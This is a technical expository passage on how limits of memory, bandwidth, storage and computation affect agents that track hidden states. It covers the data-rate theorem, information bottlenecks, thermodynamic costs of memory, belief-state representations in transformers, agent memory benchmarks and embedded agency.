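Their proofs also assume that every agent state remains possible after every update, which rules out a perfectly reliable memory. Even rare memory errors can matter over long delays. If the bit that stores the location of a safe bridge has a 1 in 10,000 chance of flipping at each step, it will be wrong 43 per cent of the time after 10,000 steps.

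*Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (Kar, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to learn the memory rule and the policy together. The agent chooses both its next agent state and its actions at random, with learned probabilities. After each episode, it adjusts these probabilities in proportion to the reward that followed each choice, so memory updates and actions that tend to precede high rewards become more likely. The agent doesn't need to know the law of the world for this, because changing its settings doesn't change how the world responds to a given history of actions.

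The method requires bounded rewards and finite sets of observations, actions and agent states. The agent's probabilities must also vary smoothly with its settings, and no setting may make a previously possible choice impossible. Kar and colleagues prove that under these conditions the agent approaches a stationary point, which need not be a good policy. Suppose that, in the two-bridge example, the agent's memory ignores the sign and its choice of bridge ignores its memory. Changing only the memory has no effect because the agent doesn't use it, and changing only the choice of bridge doesn't help because the memory contains nothing useful. The agent is therefore at a stationary point, even though it crosses the wrong bridge half the time. Random starting values and noisy updates make it unlikely to stay exactly there, but learning can be slow nearby.

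Kar and colleagues tested the method in five small simulated environments. In one, the agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart while observing only velocities. In another, it had to maintain a machine whose wear was hidden. They compared the method with two versions of an earlier one that trains the memory to predict rewards and future observations. When they took the best result from each of ten runs, the new method had the highest median score in all five environments. Its performance fluctuated more during training in some environments, which they attribute to the high variance of this kind of update.

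These results suggest that an agent with little memory may do better to store what affects its rewards than what improves its forecasts. But such a memory suits only the rewards the agent was trained on. An agent that learned to remember the sign because it had to cross a bridge might retain nothing else about the path, and would have to learn a new memory rule if its task changed.

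## What does limited bandwidth add to limited memory?

However good an agent's memory is, it can only hold what reaches the agent. A robot with plenty of storage may still receive its camera's pictures over a slow radio link. Three separate limits affect how much such an agent can learn from its past:

- bandwidth, the number of bits that reach it at each step
- storage, the number of bits about its history that its agent state holds
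- computation, the number of operations it can carry out at each step.

Any one of these can limit an agent even when the other two are ample. In the world with 20 on–off variables, for example, an agent might have room for the million or so probabilities in its belief but no time to update them, since a general update could take about a trillion multiplications. The agent's shortfall is model loss, because its agent state contains the information it needs but it can't turn that information into the right probabilities.

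### Tracking a moving quantity

Suppose that a number x changes according to

x(t+1) = a x(t) + noise,

where the noise is normally distributed with variance σ². A sensor sees x exactly but can send the agent only R bits per step. The agent knows the law and has unlimited storage and computing power. Let D be the average squared error of its estimate of x just after a message arrives.

1. Before the next message, the world multiplies the old error by a and adds new noise, so the squared error grows from D to a²D + σ².
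2. The message can reduce this by at most a factor of 2^(2R), because each bit can at best halve the typical size of the error.
3. In the long run the growth and the reduction balance, so D = (a²D + σ²)/2^(2R).

Solving for D gives

D = σ²/(2^(2R) − a²).

This holds only if R is greater than log2|a|. Otherwise the growth outpaces the reduction, and no finite error can last.

For a random walk (a = 1) with a noise variance of 1, the squared error is 1/3 at one bit per step and 1/15 at two. When an agent forecasts the next value, its log loss is about 0.21 bits per step higher at one bit than if it saw x, and about 0.05 higher at two. If a is 2, the squared error is 1/12 at two bits per step, but at one bit it grows by at least 1/4 every step, so it has no finite limit.

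Kostina and Hassibi (2016), in *Rate-cost tradeoffs in control*, give the same formula, solved for R, as a known result for normally distributed noise, and extend it to a lower bound for several variables and other kinds of noise. Actual messages do somewhat worse than the formula. For example, the best single yes-or-no message about a normally distributed number leaves 36 per cent of its variance, while the formula's minimum is 25 per cent. Kostina and Hassibi show that a simple scheme comes close to the bound if the messages can vary in length. At high precision, rounding to evenly spaced values takes only about a quarter of a bit more per step than the bound.

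In this scheme, the sensor sends only the difference between x and the agent's prediction. A random walk can wander arbitrarily far, so reporting its position would take more and more digits, but the difference stays about the same size. Good predictions therefore save bandwidth, provided the sensor can work out what the agent is predicting.

### The data-rate theorem

The threshold at log2|a| is the simplest case of the data-rate theorem. In 2004, Sekhar Tatikonda and Sanjoy Mitter proved that keeping a linear system with bounded noise under control requires a data rate of at least

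Σ log2|λ|,

where the sum covers the system's unstable eigenvalues, the factors greater than 1 in size by which some of its patterns of motion grow at each step. Girish Nair and Robin Evans showed in the same year that this threshold also determines whether a controller can keep the mean squared state bounded when the noise is unbounded. One of Kostina and Hassibi's examples has factors of 2, 1.2 and 0.3. Its threshold is about 1.26 bits per step, of which 1 comes from the first factor and 0.26 from the second. The third adds nothing because errors in that pattern shrink without any messages.

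Below the threshold, no amount of memory keeps the error bounded. After t steps the agent has received Rt bits, which can reduce an initial error by a factor of at most 2^(Rt), while the world's dynamics have multiplied that error by |a|^t. If a is 2 and the agent receives half a bit per step, the typical error grows by about 41 per cent at every step.

The theorem is about control, but Kostina and Hassibi show that prediction requires the same bandwidth if the sensor and the agent both know the agent's past actions. The sensor and the agent can then subtract the effects of those actions, which leaves the same uncertainty as in a world that nobody controls.

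An adequate data rate isn't always enough in practice. If the noise is unbounded and the agent interprets a fixed set of messages in a fixed way, a shock will eventually take x so far outside the range those messages cover that the agent can't recover. Adaptive schemes avoid this by widening the range when x is far from its target and narrowing it again afterwards. Kostina and Hassibi left open whether adaptive schemes with fixed-length messages can approach their bound.

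*Rate-Cost Tradeoffs in Nonlinear Control* (2026) extends this work to nonlinear systems, with upper and lower bounds on the rate needed to keep an agent's average cost bounded over a task of any length. Bounding the cost also bounds the mean squared state if the cost grows at least quadratically with the state's size. Without a condition like this, the state could grow without limit while the cost stayed bounded.

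### Bits per step and bits in storage

Wen, Precup and colleagues (2025), in *Capacity-Constrained Continual Learning*, derive the corresponding formula for limited storage. They cap the information that the agent state holds about the history at B bits. For a single hidden variable that settles into a stable range, the lowest achievable squared error is

E(B) = E(∞) + [E(0) − E(∞)]/2^(2B),

where E(0) is the error of an agent that stores nothing and E(∞) is the error of a Kalman filter with unlimited storage.

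The table applies both formulas to the earlier Kalman filter example, in which the hidden variable is multiplied by 0.9 at each step and the shocks and observation errors both have variance 1. In the last column, the sensor runs the Kalman filter and sends its estimate to an agent with unlimited storage.

| Bits | Squared error if the agent stores this many bits | Squared error if it receives this many bits per step |
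|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.263 | 5.263 |
| 1 | 1.764 | 0.875 |
| 2 | 0.889 | 0.656 |
| 3 | 0.670 | 0.611 |
| Unlimited | 0.597 | 0.597 |

Receiving one bit per step is more useful than storing one bit because the agent can combine many messages. In this example, an agent that receives one bit per step ends up with about two bits of information about the filter's current estimate.

An agent with unlimited storage can track a random walk x with a squared error of 1/3 by receiving one bit per step. But no fixed amount of storage is enough to track it forever, because the range of likely positions keeps growing. At a given precision, storing the position takes about half a bit more each time the elapsed time doubles. If the agent can push x back towards zero after each message, its estimate of where x will go next is always zero, so it has no position to store. Acting on the world can therefore greatly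 reduce the storage an agent needs, though it doesn't reduce the bandwidth.

Wen and colleagues limit the average information stored, which is easier to analyse than a fixed number of memory cells. With one bit, the best memory is three-quarters of the Kalman filter's estimate plus random noise that represents the lost precision. For a single variable, the agent can always update this memory from its previous agent state and the new observation. For several variables, Wen and colleagues prove this only under certain conditions and leave open whether those conditions are necessary.

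### Choosing what to keep

When an agent can't store everything, it has to decide which information about the past is worth keeping. The predictive information bottleneck formalises this choice. It selects the memory that minimises

I(past; memory) − β · I(memory; future).

The first term is how much information the memory holds about the past, and the second is how much it provides about the future. The number β sets how many bits about the past the agent will store, at most, for each extra bit about the future. *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases* describes the two extremes of the general method. As β approaches 0, only compression matters, and as β grows without limit, prediction takes priority. In the second limit, the smallest memory that loses no information about the future is the predictive state, which takes as many bits as the statistical complexity.

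Varying β traces a curve showing the most information a memory can provide about the future for each amount it stores about the past. *On Predictive Information in RNNs* (2019) gives two upper limits on this curve. A memory can't provide more information about the future than it holds about the past, or more than the past and future share. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) explains that the curve's slope at each point is 1/β, so the slope shows how much predictive information an agent would gain from a little more storage.

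The curve has an exact formula when all the variables are normally distributed. *Predictive information in a sensory population* (2013) uses this formula for a moving object whose position and velocity together are Markovian, so only their latest values matter for prediction. The same reasoning applies to a variable that the agent sees exactly and whose next value is 0.9 times its current value plus noise.

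| Bits kept about the past | Bits provided about the future |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.675 |
| 2 | 1.028 |
| 3 | 1.151 |
| 4 | 1.186 |
| Unlimited | 1.198 |

The fourth bit of memory adds only about 0.03 bits of predictive information. Even the first tiny fraction of a bit adds just 0.81 bits of predictive information per bit stored, so an agent with β below about 1.23 should store nothing.

The curve also depends on how far ahead the agent must predict. For predictions ten steps ahead, even unlimited memory of this variable provides only 0.09 bits. *Characterizing information loss in a chaotic double pendulum with the Information Bottleneck* (2022) uses machine learning to trace such curves for one pendulum hanging from another. The dynamics of that system determine how quickly information about the present stops being useful for prediction.

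Like log loss, the information bottleneck weights every bit about the future equally, even though some bits matter more to an agent than others. It also optimizes the memory for a single moment, without requiring that the agent can compute that memory from its previous memory and the latest observation.

### The energy cost of useless memory

Storage has a physical cost too. *Trade-offs between cost and information in cellular prediction* (2023) notes that a cell needs proteins, energy and time to store information about its surroundings. Still, Sivak and colleagues (2012), in *The thermodynamics of prediction*, calculate how much energy is wasted when a memory holds information that doesn't help prediction. They consider a physical system with state s(t) that responds to a changing signal x(t). When the signal changes from x(t) to x(t+1), the average energy dissipated is

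W = kT [I(s(t); x(t)) − I(s(t); x(t+1))],

where T is the temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant and the information is in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats). The first term is what the system's state reveals about the present signal, and the second is what it reveals about the next one. Still and colleagues call the difference nostalgia.

Suppose the signal is equally often 0 and 1 and flips with probability 0.1 at each step. A memory that matches it almost perfectly holds nearly one bit of information about the present signal but only 0.53 bits about the next. At room temperature, the remaining 0.47 bits require about 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per step. A full bit requires only about a thirtieth of the energy that a cell gets from one molecule of ATP. This much energy could matter to a molecular machine but is negligible for an ordinary computer.

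Adding up the nostalgia over time gives a lower bound on the total dissipation, since the system also dissipates energy as it settles after each change. This bound also strengthens Landauer's principle, which says that erasing a bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat. The minimum heat becomes the sum of a term for the erased information and a term for the nostalgia.

The derivation assumes that the system starts in equilibrium and stays in contact with surroundings at a fixed temperature. The system's next state must depend only on its present state and the new signal, and the system must not affect the signal, which excludes any agent whose actions change what it observes. The formula also uses only the present and next values of the signal, so a stored bit recording which bridge is safe adds no nostalgia while the signal is unrelated to it, whether or not the agent ever reaches the bridges.

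*Energy dissipation and information flow in coupled Markovian systems* (2018) finds that nostalgia is close to the total dissipation when the system settles quickly and the signal affects it strongly, but can be a much smaller share in other cases. *The fundamental thermodynamic bounds on finite models* (2019) derives a related bound for exact predictors, which must dissipate energy for information that they stored in case it mattered and then discarded unused. Crypticity measures this kind of extra storage.

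However, a sensor that dissipates more energy can sometimes predict better. *Prediction and Dissipation in Biochemical Sensing* (2013) studies a sensor that follows a regularly oscillating signal. The signal's present value alone doesn't show whether it is rising or falling, but a sensor that lags behind retains some evidence of this from the past. Over some time intervals, a slower sensor therefore predicts better than one that tracks the signal perfectly, even though its lag dissipates energy.

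### When it is best to forget

An agent with a fixed information budget may do best to forget things it will need again. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of an agent that predicts electricity prices in a world with two seasons, each with its own fixed pattern. A large agent can learn both patterns and stop learning. An agent with room for only one should replace the old pattern whenever the season changes.

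Whether this works depends on how quickly the agent relearns compared with how long each season lasts. If each season lasts 180 days and relearning takes 10, the agent will have the right pattern about 94 per cent of the time. If it always kept the first pattern, it would be right only half the time. But if the seasons lasted 10 days, it would spend all its time relearning, and a rougher rule that covered both seasons might be better.

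In this argument, the agent's performance is its average reward over an unlimited future. Forgetting something therefore lowers performance only if it recurs, and then only by the reward lost while the agent relearns it. The agent's shortfall persists despite experience, whereas it would disappear if the agent had enough capacity to learn everything relevant.

Computation, rather than storage, may limit what an agent retains. In a neural network that learns from each observation once, the computation per step grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so a cap on computation also caps the network's size. An agent could keep its whole history in a separate store, but searching that store takes longer as it grows. Networks also tend to retain much less information from their data than their parameters could hold. A small network often performs much better when trained on a larger network's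 outputs than when trained directly on the original data, which suggests that its size isn't the only limit on its performance.

Wen and colleagues describe a case where one can calculate exactly what an agent should leave out. In one of their experiments, the agent tracks 300 independent hidden variables with equal amounts of noise. At each step, 100 of them are multiplied by 0.99, another 100 by 0.95 and the rest by 0.9. According to their formula, the agent should use about its first 118 bits only for the slowest-decaying group, and should store nothing about the fastest-decaying group until it has about 223 bits. The slow variables come first because they vary more widely, so ignoring them would cause larger errors. The agent should also use less storage for variables it observes poorly, since it has less information about them to keep.

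This extends the case for selective memory, but only to the current values of variables whose laws the agent already knows. It doesn't show when an agent should discard something it has learned, such as a seasonal pattern.

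## Do trained networks track what they cannot observe?

A neural network trained only to predict the next symbol, or only to earn reward, might learn to maintain something like a belief state, or it might rely on shortcuts. Some theorems derive what an agent must know from how well it performs. Experiments provide more direct evidence by examining the activations of trained networks or by testing what they can remember.

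### Recovering a law from an agent's choices

In 2025, Jonathan Richens, Tom Everitt and David Abel proved that one can reconstruct the dynamics of a fully observed world from the choices of any deterministic agent that is good enough at a wide range of goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends this result to stochastic agents and partially observed worlds.

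The method uses forced choices to estimate the probability p that action a in state s leads to state s′. We ask the agent to take a in s a total of n times, and to commit with its first action to either "at most k of the attempts will lead to s′" or "more than k will". As k increases, a good agent switches from "more than k" to "at most k" when k is close to np, so dividing the switching point by n gives an estimate of p.

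A nearly optimal agent may switch too early or too late. In an example from Cifuentes, p is 0.35, n is 20, and the agent achieves each goal with at least 80 per cent of the highest possible probability. It must favor "more than k" up to k = 5 and "at most k" from k = 8, but may favor either at k = 6 and k = 7. The estimate of p is therefore 0.25, 0.30 or 0.35, depending on where the agent switches.

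In general, let δ be the largest fraction of the best success probability that the agent gives up on any goal. The error in p is then at most

√(2p(1 − p)L/n) + 2L/(3n) + 1/n, where L = ln[2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)].

A goal with n attempts has depth 2n + 1 (the number of subgoals in its longest sequence), so the error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the depth. If δ is 0.2 and p is 1/2, the error is at most 8.7 percentage points with 100 attempts and 0.7 points with 10,000. The formula requires δ to be below 1/2 because an agent that always tossed a coin between the two outcomes would have at least half the best chance of success, yet its choices would carry no information.

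For deterministic agents, Cifuentes gets a smaller error from simpler goals, in which the agent chooses between r successes in a row and s failures in a row. If an optimal agent prefers one success to eight failures in a row, but prefers seven failures in a row to one success, then the probability of success p must lie between about 0.188 and 0.203. With these goals, the error shrinks as (log n)/n.

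### Knowing the law without tracking the state

Cifuentes's bound for random policies still holds when the agent can't see the state at all. The goals have no time limit, so an agent that moves at random will eventually take action a in state s as often as required. Once it has made its first choice, observations can't improve its chances.

This also limits what the theorem implies. The agent needs information about the world's transition probabilities to choose well at the start, but it can then ignore every observation and never form a belief about where it is. As Cifuentes points out, it may even achieve a goal without knowing that it has.

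The result also depends on stating the goals in terms of hidden states. If every state looks the same and the goals concern only observations, an optimal agent doesn't need to know the transition probabilities. Cifuentes leaves open which parts of the law one could recover from goals about observations, and notes that the theorem might fail if success counted for less the longer it took.

### What good bets require of memory

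*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) studies bets about observations instead. The agent has a history and a fixed sequence of future actions, and bets on whether the resulting observations will fall in a given set. Its regret is the fraction by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible chance. Unlike Cifuentes, Nayebi requires this regret to be small only on average over many bets.

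An agent's memory may merge two histories that call for opposite bets. Suppose that an event has probability at least 1/2 + γ after one history and at most 1/2 − γ after the other. If such merged cases make up a fraction q of the evaluation, the agent's average regret is at least

q · 2γ/(1 + 2γ).

In the even process, this can force an agent to remember the parity bit, even though, as noted earlier, the bit doesn't help it guess the next symbol. Suppose the agent can bet that the next three symbols will be 100, 101 or 111. The bet is certain to win after an odd number of 1s, but has a 1/4 probability of winning after an even number. Here γ is 1/4, so an agent that can't tell the two cases apart has an average regret of at least one-third across them. The memory an agent needs therefore depends on what its tasks require it to predict.

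The same reasoning applies to an agent that faces a mixture of tasks. If the right bet on a question reverses under a hidden condition, the agent can't do well across the mixture unless its memory distinguishes when the condition holds. Nayebi compares the function of variables that track such conditions to the function of emotion in animals, without claiming that the agent has feelings.

Good bets don't reveal exact probabilities. An agent makes the same choice whether an event has a 60 or a 90 per cent chance, and Nayebi constructs pairs of worlds in which every optimal bet at some history is the same but the probabilities differ. To recover the probabilities, we can offer the agent a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of success. With K evenly spaced lotteries, the mean squared error of the recovered probabilities is at most

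2 × average regret + 1/(4K²).

With ten lotteries and no regret, this gives a typical error of at most 5 percentage points, but an average regret of 1 per cent raises that limit to 15. If a finite set of these probabilities evolves linearly as new observations arrive, one can also recover the update rule.

Nayebi also proves a version of the theorem about transition probabilities in fully observed worlds. For one choice of a free parameter in the bound, the average error after n attempts is at most about 1.73/√n + 1.5 × average regret, plus a term that shrinks as 1/n. With a regret of 2 per cent, the bound is about 20 percentage points at 100 attempts and 5 points at 10,000, and it never falls below 3. Deeper goals can't remove those 3 points because an agent with a small average regret can still be badly wrong about a few transitions, whereas Cifuentes requires the agent to do well on every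 goal. When n is 1, the agent only needs to know whether p is above or below 1/2.

### What the theorems leave open

Neither theorem shows how an agent stores what it knows. Cifuentes's procedure treats the agent as a black box and combines its answers to many questions. Those answers could come from an explicit model, a lookup table or a calculation the agent makes only when asked.

In Nayebi's theorem, the memory can be any function of the history, so a complete transcript meets the requirement because no two histories share the same transcript. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, has such a transcript as long as the whole history fits in its context window. To bet well, it must extract the relevant distinctions at some point, but it doesn't have to keep a belief that it updates with each observation.

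Both theorems also assume a world with finitely many states and a fixed law. Their guarantees apply only to agents that do well on these unusual goals, which ordinary training may never include.

Even perfect knowledge of the transition probabilities would not always be enough to determine whether a different action would have changed the outcome. Suppose a hidden fair coin toss alone determines the next state in one world, while in another the agent's action determines whether heads leads to state 0 or state 1. In both worlds, either action leads to each state half the time, so the transition probabilities are the same. But a different action would have changed the outcome only in the second world.

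### Beliefs in a transformer's activations

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers to predict the output of known hidden Markov models. Because the models were known, the researchers could calculate the belief state that an ideal observer would have after each input. A transformer represents each position in a sequence by a list of numbers, called the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. The researchers recorded these numbers for every possible input and used linear regression to map them to the ideal observer's belief states.

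Their first process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three symbols, like the three-room example described earlier, and an observer's possible beliefs about the hidden state form a fractal. The network's final layer had 64 activations at each position, and the regression found a two-dimensional projection of them that closely reproduced the fractal.

Several controls make it unlikely that the regression created this pattern by itself:

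- The fractal appeared gradually during training.
- A regression fitted to 20 per cent of the data also worked on the other 80 per cent.
- When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression placed every point near the center.

Mess3 is a weak test of whether a network tracks more than it needs to predict the next symbol. Each belief gives a different set of probabilities for that symbol, so a network that predicts it accurately must contain the belief in some form. A linear map could recover the belief, which is still notable.

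The second process provides a stronger test. It repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. An observer who knows the current position in the cycle and has just seen the first random bit gives the next symbol even odds, whatever that bit was. The bit still matters because it helps determine the symbol after next. An observer can hold 36 distinct beliefs about the process's state, many of which give the same next-symbol forecast.

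The network represented these beliefs differently. Distances between its representations matched distances between the true beliefs with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit, but matched distances between next-symbol forecasts with an R² of only 0.31. Training on next-symbol prediction can produce such representations because later positions in a transformer use activations from earlier ones, so information that doesn't help predict the next symbol can still improve a later forecast.

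Shai and colleagues found the full set of beliefs in the activations of all this network's layers together, but not in the final layer alone. This fits their theory, since the final layer only has to produce the next forecast. But combining the layers also gives the regression many more inputs, so the result is less striking than finding the beliefs in a single layer.

### How attention changes the update

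An exact belief update is sequential. Each symbol updates the current belief by multiplication, so its effect depends on everything before it. A transformer processes all positions in parallel and moves information between them by attention, which takes a weighted sum of contributions from earlier positions.

The two-room world described earlier shows why a sum may not be enough. The object switches rooms with probability 0.3, and the sensor is right three-quarters of the time. One report raises the probability of the reported room from 0.5 to 0.75. A step later, the chance of a switch has reduced this gain from 0.25 to 0.10. Adding the effects of two matching reports gives a probability of 0.85, but the exact update gives 0.82. If the reports conflict, the sum gives 0.65 for the most recently reported room, and the exact update gives 0.67.

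Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, found evidence that attention carries out a partial, parallel version of the Bayesian update. They modified the equations for optimal prediction to respect the limits of attention, and the results predicted the network's attention pattern in detail, along with the vectors that represent each symbol and the vectors that the attention heads write.

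The network's intermediate representations also form fractals. *Constrained Belief Updating and Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* describes these as distinct from the fractals formed by an optimal predictor's beliefs, but closely related to them. Shai and colleagues found nearly correct beliefs in the final layer for Mess3, so later parts of a network may correct some of the distortion that attention introduces.

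### Does the network use what a regression can read?

A regression can find information that the network never uses. A belief is a function of past symbols, and a transformer's activations contain a great deal of information about those symbols. Shai and colleagues' controls show that the pattern reflects real information in the activations, but not that the network uses it. Shai and colleagues also found that the network's predictions improved during training as the beliefs became easier to read from its activations. We would expect this if the network used the beliefs, but something else could have caused both improvements.

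Piotrowski and colleagues partly answer the objection, because their equations describe both the representations and the calculation that produces them. A more direct test would be to alter the activations to represent a different belief and check whether the forecasts change to match. Changing a belief without changing its next-symbol forecast, then checking whether later forecasts change, would be especially informative.

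Kenneth Li and colleagues ran a similar test in 2022 on a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network received only the sequence of moves, but the researchers could read the board position from its activations. When they altered the activations to represent a different position, the predicted moves changed to fit that position. The network was therefore using information about a state it had never observed. But the moves in Othello determine the board exactly, so this test doesn't show that a network uses probabilities over possible states when its observations leave the state uncertain.

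### How much can learning agents remember?

Performance tests avoid the problem of decoding, because if a task requires remembering something, an agent that succeeds must have used that memory. In *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) built environments where they could set how much memory an agent needs. In the simplest, each new number is the fractional part of the sum of the last k numbers, and the agent guesses which of eight equal intervals the next number will fall in. If it knows all but one of the last k numbers and nothing else, it can do no better than chance.

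Four kinds of memory network trained for a million steps each. A simple recurrent network, a 1990 design, did best for k up to 4. From k = 5, all four were near chance, including the widely used LSTM. Storing five numbers takes very little memory, so the networks probably failed because it is hard to learn what to store and how to combine it.

All the networks did much worse when the rule varied between episodes, but changing the rule within an episode made little difference. Wang and colleagues conclude that variation between episodes is harder to learn. In these worlds, though, the first number of an episode determined which rule applied, so the agent also had to remember that number or infer the rule from later ones.

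Memory can also hurt performance. In another set of worlds, the current observation was enough to choose the best action, but rewards arrived late. As the delay grew, performance fell more for the LSTM and one other memory network than for a network with no memory. The researchers attribute this to interference from old observations that the networks should have discarded.

### Learning what to keep

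In *Beyond Sliding Windows* (Nangue Tasse, Riemer and colleagues, 2025), agents learn which observations to discard. Each agent has a fixed number of memory slots and chooses an observation to drop whenever a new one arrives. It learns these choices from reward, as it learns its other actions.

The researchers tested the method in a corridor like the one Sinha and colleagues used, with a sign at the start and a turn at the end. Two slots are enough, one for the sign and one for the current view. With three network designs, agents trained on a corridor of length 16 still turned correctly every time when the researchers lengthened it to a million. Agents trained with a 16-step window failed in the long corridor.

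With two slots, the agent acts perfectly but can't forecast its reward accurately because it doesn't know how far it has to go. In a corridor with three identical squares and a discount factor of 0.9, it would value all three at 0.81, while their true values range from 0.73 to 0.90. The proof that Q-learning finds the best policy with this memory assumes that histories that lead to the same memory have the same value, which isn't true here. In the experiments, Q-learning still performed as well as an agent with a long enough window.

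The method also worked on a simulated robot arm whose target was visible for only two steps out of every 50. An agent with four slots succeeded more often than one with a 50-step window. Both here and in the corridor, however, the researchers knew in advance how many slots the task required.

Slots that hold raw observations can't replace every recursive memory. During a run of 1s in the even process, an agent's slots can lose 0s but not gain them, so their contents eventually stop changing. But the parity of the run's length keeps alternating, so the agent loses track of it however many slots it has.

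### Compressing the history of language-model agents

A language-model agent usually works from a transcript of its reasoning, its actions and their results. The transcript grows with every step and takes more computation to process. In *StateComp*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on the activations of a separate language model to identify earlier steps that no longer need to be kept in full. Their system replaces long enough runs of these steps with summaries.

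On 260 tasks in coding, office work, security and web use, the method cut the number of tokens the models read and wrote by 52 per cent. The average score changed from 0.699 to 0.703. The researchers compared the method with simpler ones on 40 of the tasks.

| What the agent kept | Average score | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.675 | 75.5 |
| Last 5 steps | 0.564 | 118.1 |
| Last 10 steps | 0.621 | 79.4 |
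| Last 20 steps | 0.687 | 80.8 |
| Periodic summaries (n = 5) | 0.702 | 94.9 |
| Summaries of steps chosen by the classifier | 0.715 | 43.8 |

The shortest window lowered the score and increased total token use. Shortening the visible history can change how an agent approaches a task, and the extra work may use more tokens than the shorter transcript saves. A window of 20 steps did about as well as the full history. With only 40 tasks, differences of a few hundredths in score may be due to chance, and Wang and colleagues present lower cost, not better performance, as the main benefit.

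The classifier is not very accurate. Given one step that the agent can safely lose and one that it still needs, it ranks the first above the second about 71 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Only about 6 per cent of the labeled examples were safe to compress, and the system doesn't retrieve the original text after replacing it. The classifier is therefore designed to be cautious, since keeping an unnecessary step uses some tokens but discarding a necessary one can ruin the task.

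## Does being part of the world limit what an agent can model?

A neural network in a typical experiment runs outside the world it predicts, so researchers can enlarge the network without changing that world. An embedded agent uses part of the world to model the world, so enlarging its model changes what it has to predict. A complete model would also have to cover the part used for modeling.

Demski and Garrabrant contrast two imaginary agents. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, and his mind is big enough to hold the whole game, along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to predict and change. She has no well-defined input and output channels, and she is smaller than her environment. She can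 reason about and improve herself, and she is made of the same kinds of parts as everything around her.

Marcus Hutter's AIXI is the best-known theoretical model of a dualistic agent like Alexei. It considers every computable environment that fits its observations, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI itself is uncomputable, so none of the environments it considers could contain it.

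Demski and Garrabrant argue that Emmy can't model her world in the same way. A fully detailed model of the world would include a fully detailed model of Emmy, which alone would be as big as Emmy and leave no room in her head for anything else. She therefore can't store even one complete hypothesis about her world, let alone start with a large collection that includes the true one.

We can make this limit precise for one kind of model by counting states. Suppose the world consists of 1,000 on–off switches and Emmy consists of 100 of them. The world has 2^1000 possible states and Emmy has 2^100, so she can't be in a different state for each state of the world. On average, each of her states has to stand for 2^900 states of the world.

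### A program that contains its own description

The counting argument applies to a model that has to be able to match any state of the world. A particular world may have a much shorter description, and that description can include the agent. Computer scientists call a program that prints its own text a quine, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. The trick also works in English:

Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

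An instruction can tell its reader to write out the instruction itself. It doesn't need to contain a copy of the copy, because it can quote a phrase that the reader uses twice. Stephen Kleene proved a general version of this result, called the recursion theorem, in 1938. For any computable task that takes a program's text as input, some program carries out the task on its own text. A model of the world can therefore include the agent that uses it without containing an endless series of models within models.

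Demski and Garrabrant themselves use quining in a thought experiment where an agent and its universe are two programs that refer to each other. They also acknowledge that an agent smaller than its world might know the true physics and starting conditions but be able to work out only very rough consequences. So their size argument rules out a full-size copy of the world inside the agent, but not a short description from which the agent could in principle derive every detail.

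The Game of Life, which John Conway introduced in 1970, shows how short such a description can be. Its world is an infinite grid of cells, each alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbors are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. One pattern of five live cells takes 1,103 steps to settle down and leaves 116 live cells, some of them far from the original five. The rule, the five starting cells and the number of steps taken so far completely describe the grid at any step.

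Most states have no short description. Of all possible patterns on a 1,000×1,000 patch, fewer than one in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than a full list of its million cells, because there are far fewer short descriptions than patterns. If the world's law involves chance, each coin toss also adds a bit to the description of the world's state. The quine reply therefore helps an agent only if its world is regular enough.

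### From a description to a forecast

An agent with a complete description of its world's laws may still not know the world's present state. In Conway's Game of Life, it would also have to know the starting pattern, how many steps have passed, and which part of the grid it occupies.

Even an agent that knew all this would have to calculate what happens next before it happens. The agent's calculations take place in the world, and Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) point out in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* that a machine inside a world may need several of the world's steps for each step of its own. If a simulation takes ten steps of the world for each step it simulates, it will have reached only step 100 when the world is at step 1,000. If the simulation includes the agent, it will show the agent as it was at step 100, when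 it had simulated only as far as step 10.

For some patterns in Life, we can predict a distant state without simulating every step before it. A glider, a moving pattern of five cells, regains its shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. After a million steps, an undisturbed glider will be 250,000 cells along. But Life can carry out any computation, so no shortcut works for every pattern. There isn't even an algorithm that can always tell whether a starting pattern will eventually die out.

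The agent also needs to know enough of the present state. Influences in Life travel at most one cell per step, so the agent can ignore everything beyond a certain distance, but this distance grows with the length of the forecast. The state of a 100×100 patch k steps from now can depend on (100 + 2k)² present cells, which is a 120×120 block for a ten-step forecast. An observer who sees only the patch can be sure of the future of a central region of (100 − 2k)² cells, which shrinks with each step and disappears at k = 50.

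| Steps ahead | Cells on which the patch's future can depend | Cells whose future the patch alone always determines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,404 | 9,604 |
| 10 | 14,400 | 6,400 |
| 25 | 22,500 | 2,500 |
| 50 | 40,000 | 0 |
| 100 | 90,000 | 0 |

An agent that filled the whole patch could store at most 10,000 bits. Its own state ten steps from now can depend on 14,400 bits, so in the worst case it can't store all the information it needs to forecast itself exactly. It may be able to infer something about the cells just outside the patch from its history, since they have affected its edge. But its history contains no information about a glider that has not yet arrived, just as the light emitter's early decay contained none about the distant mirror.

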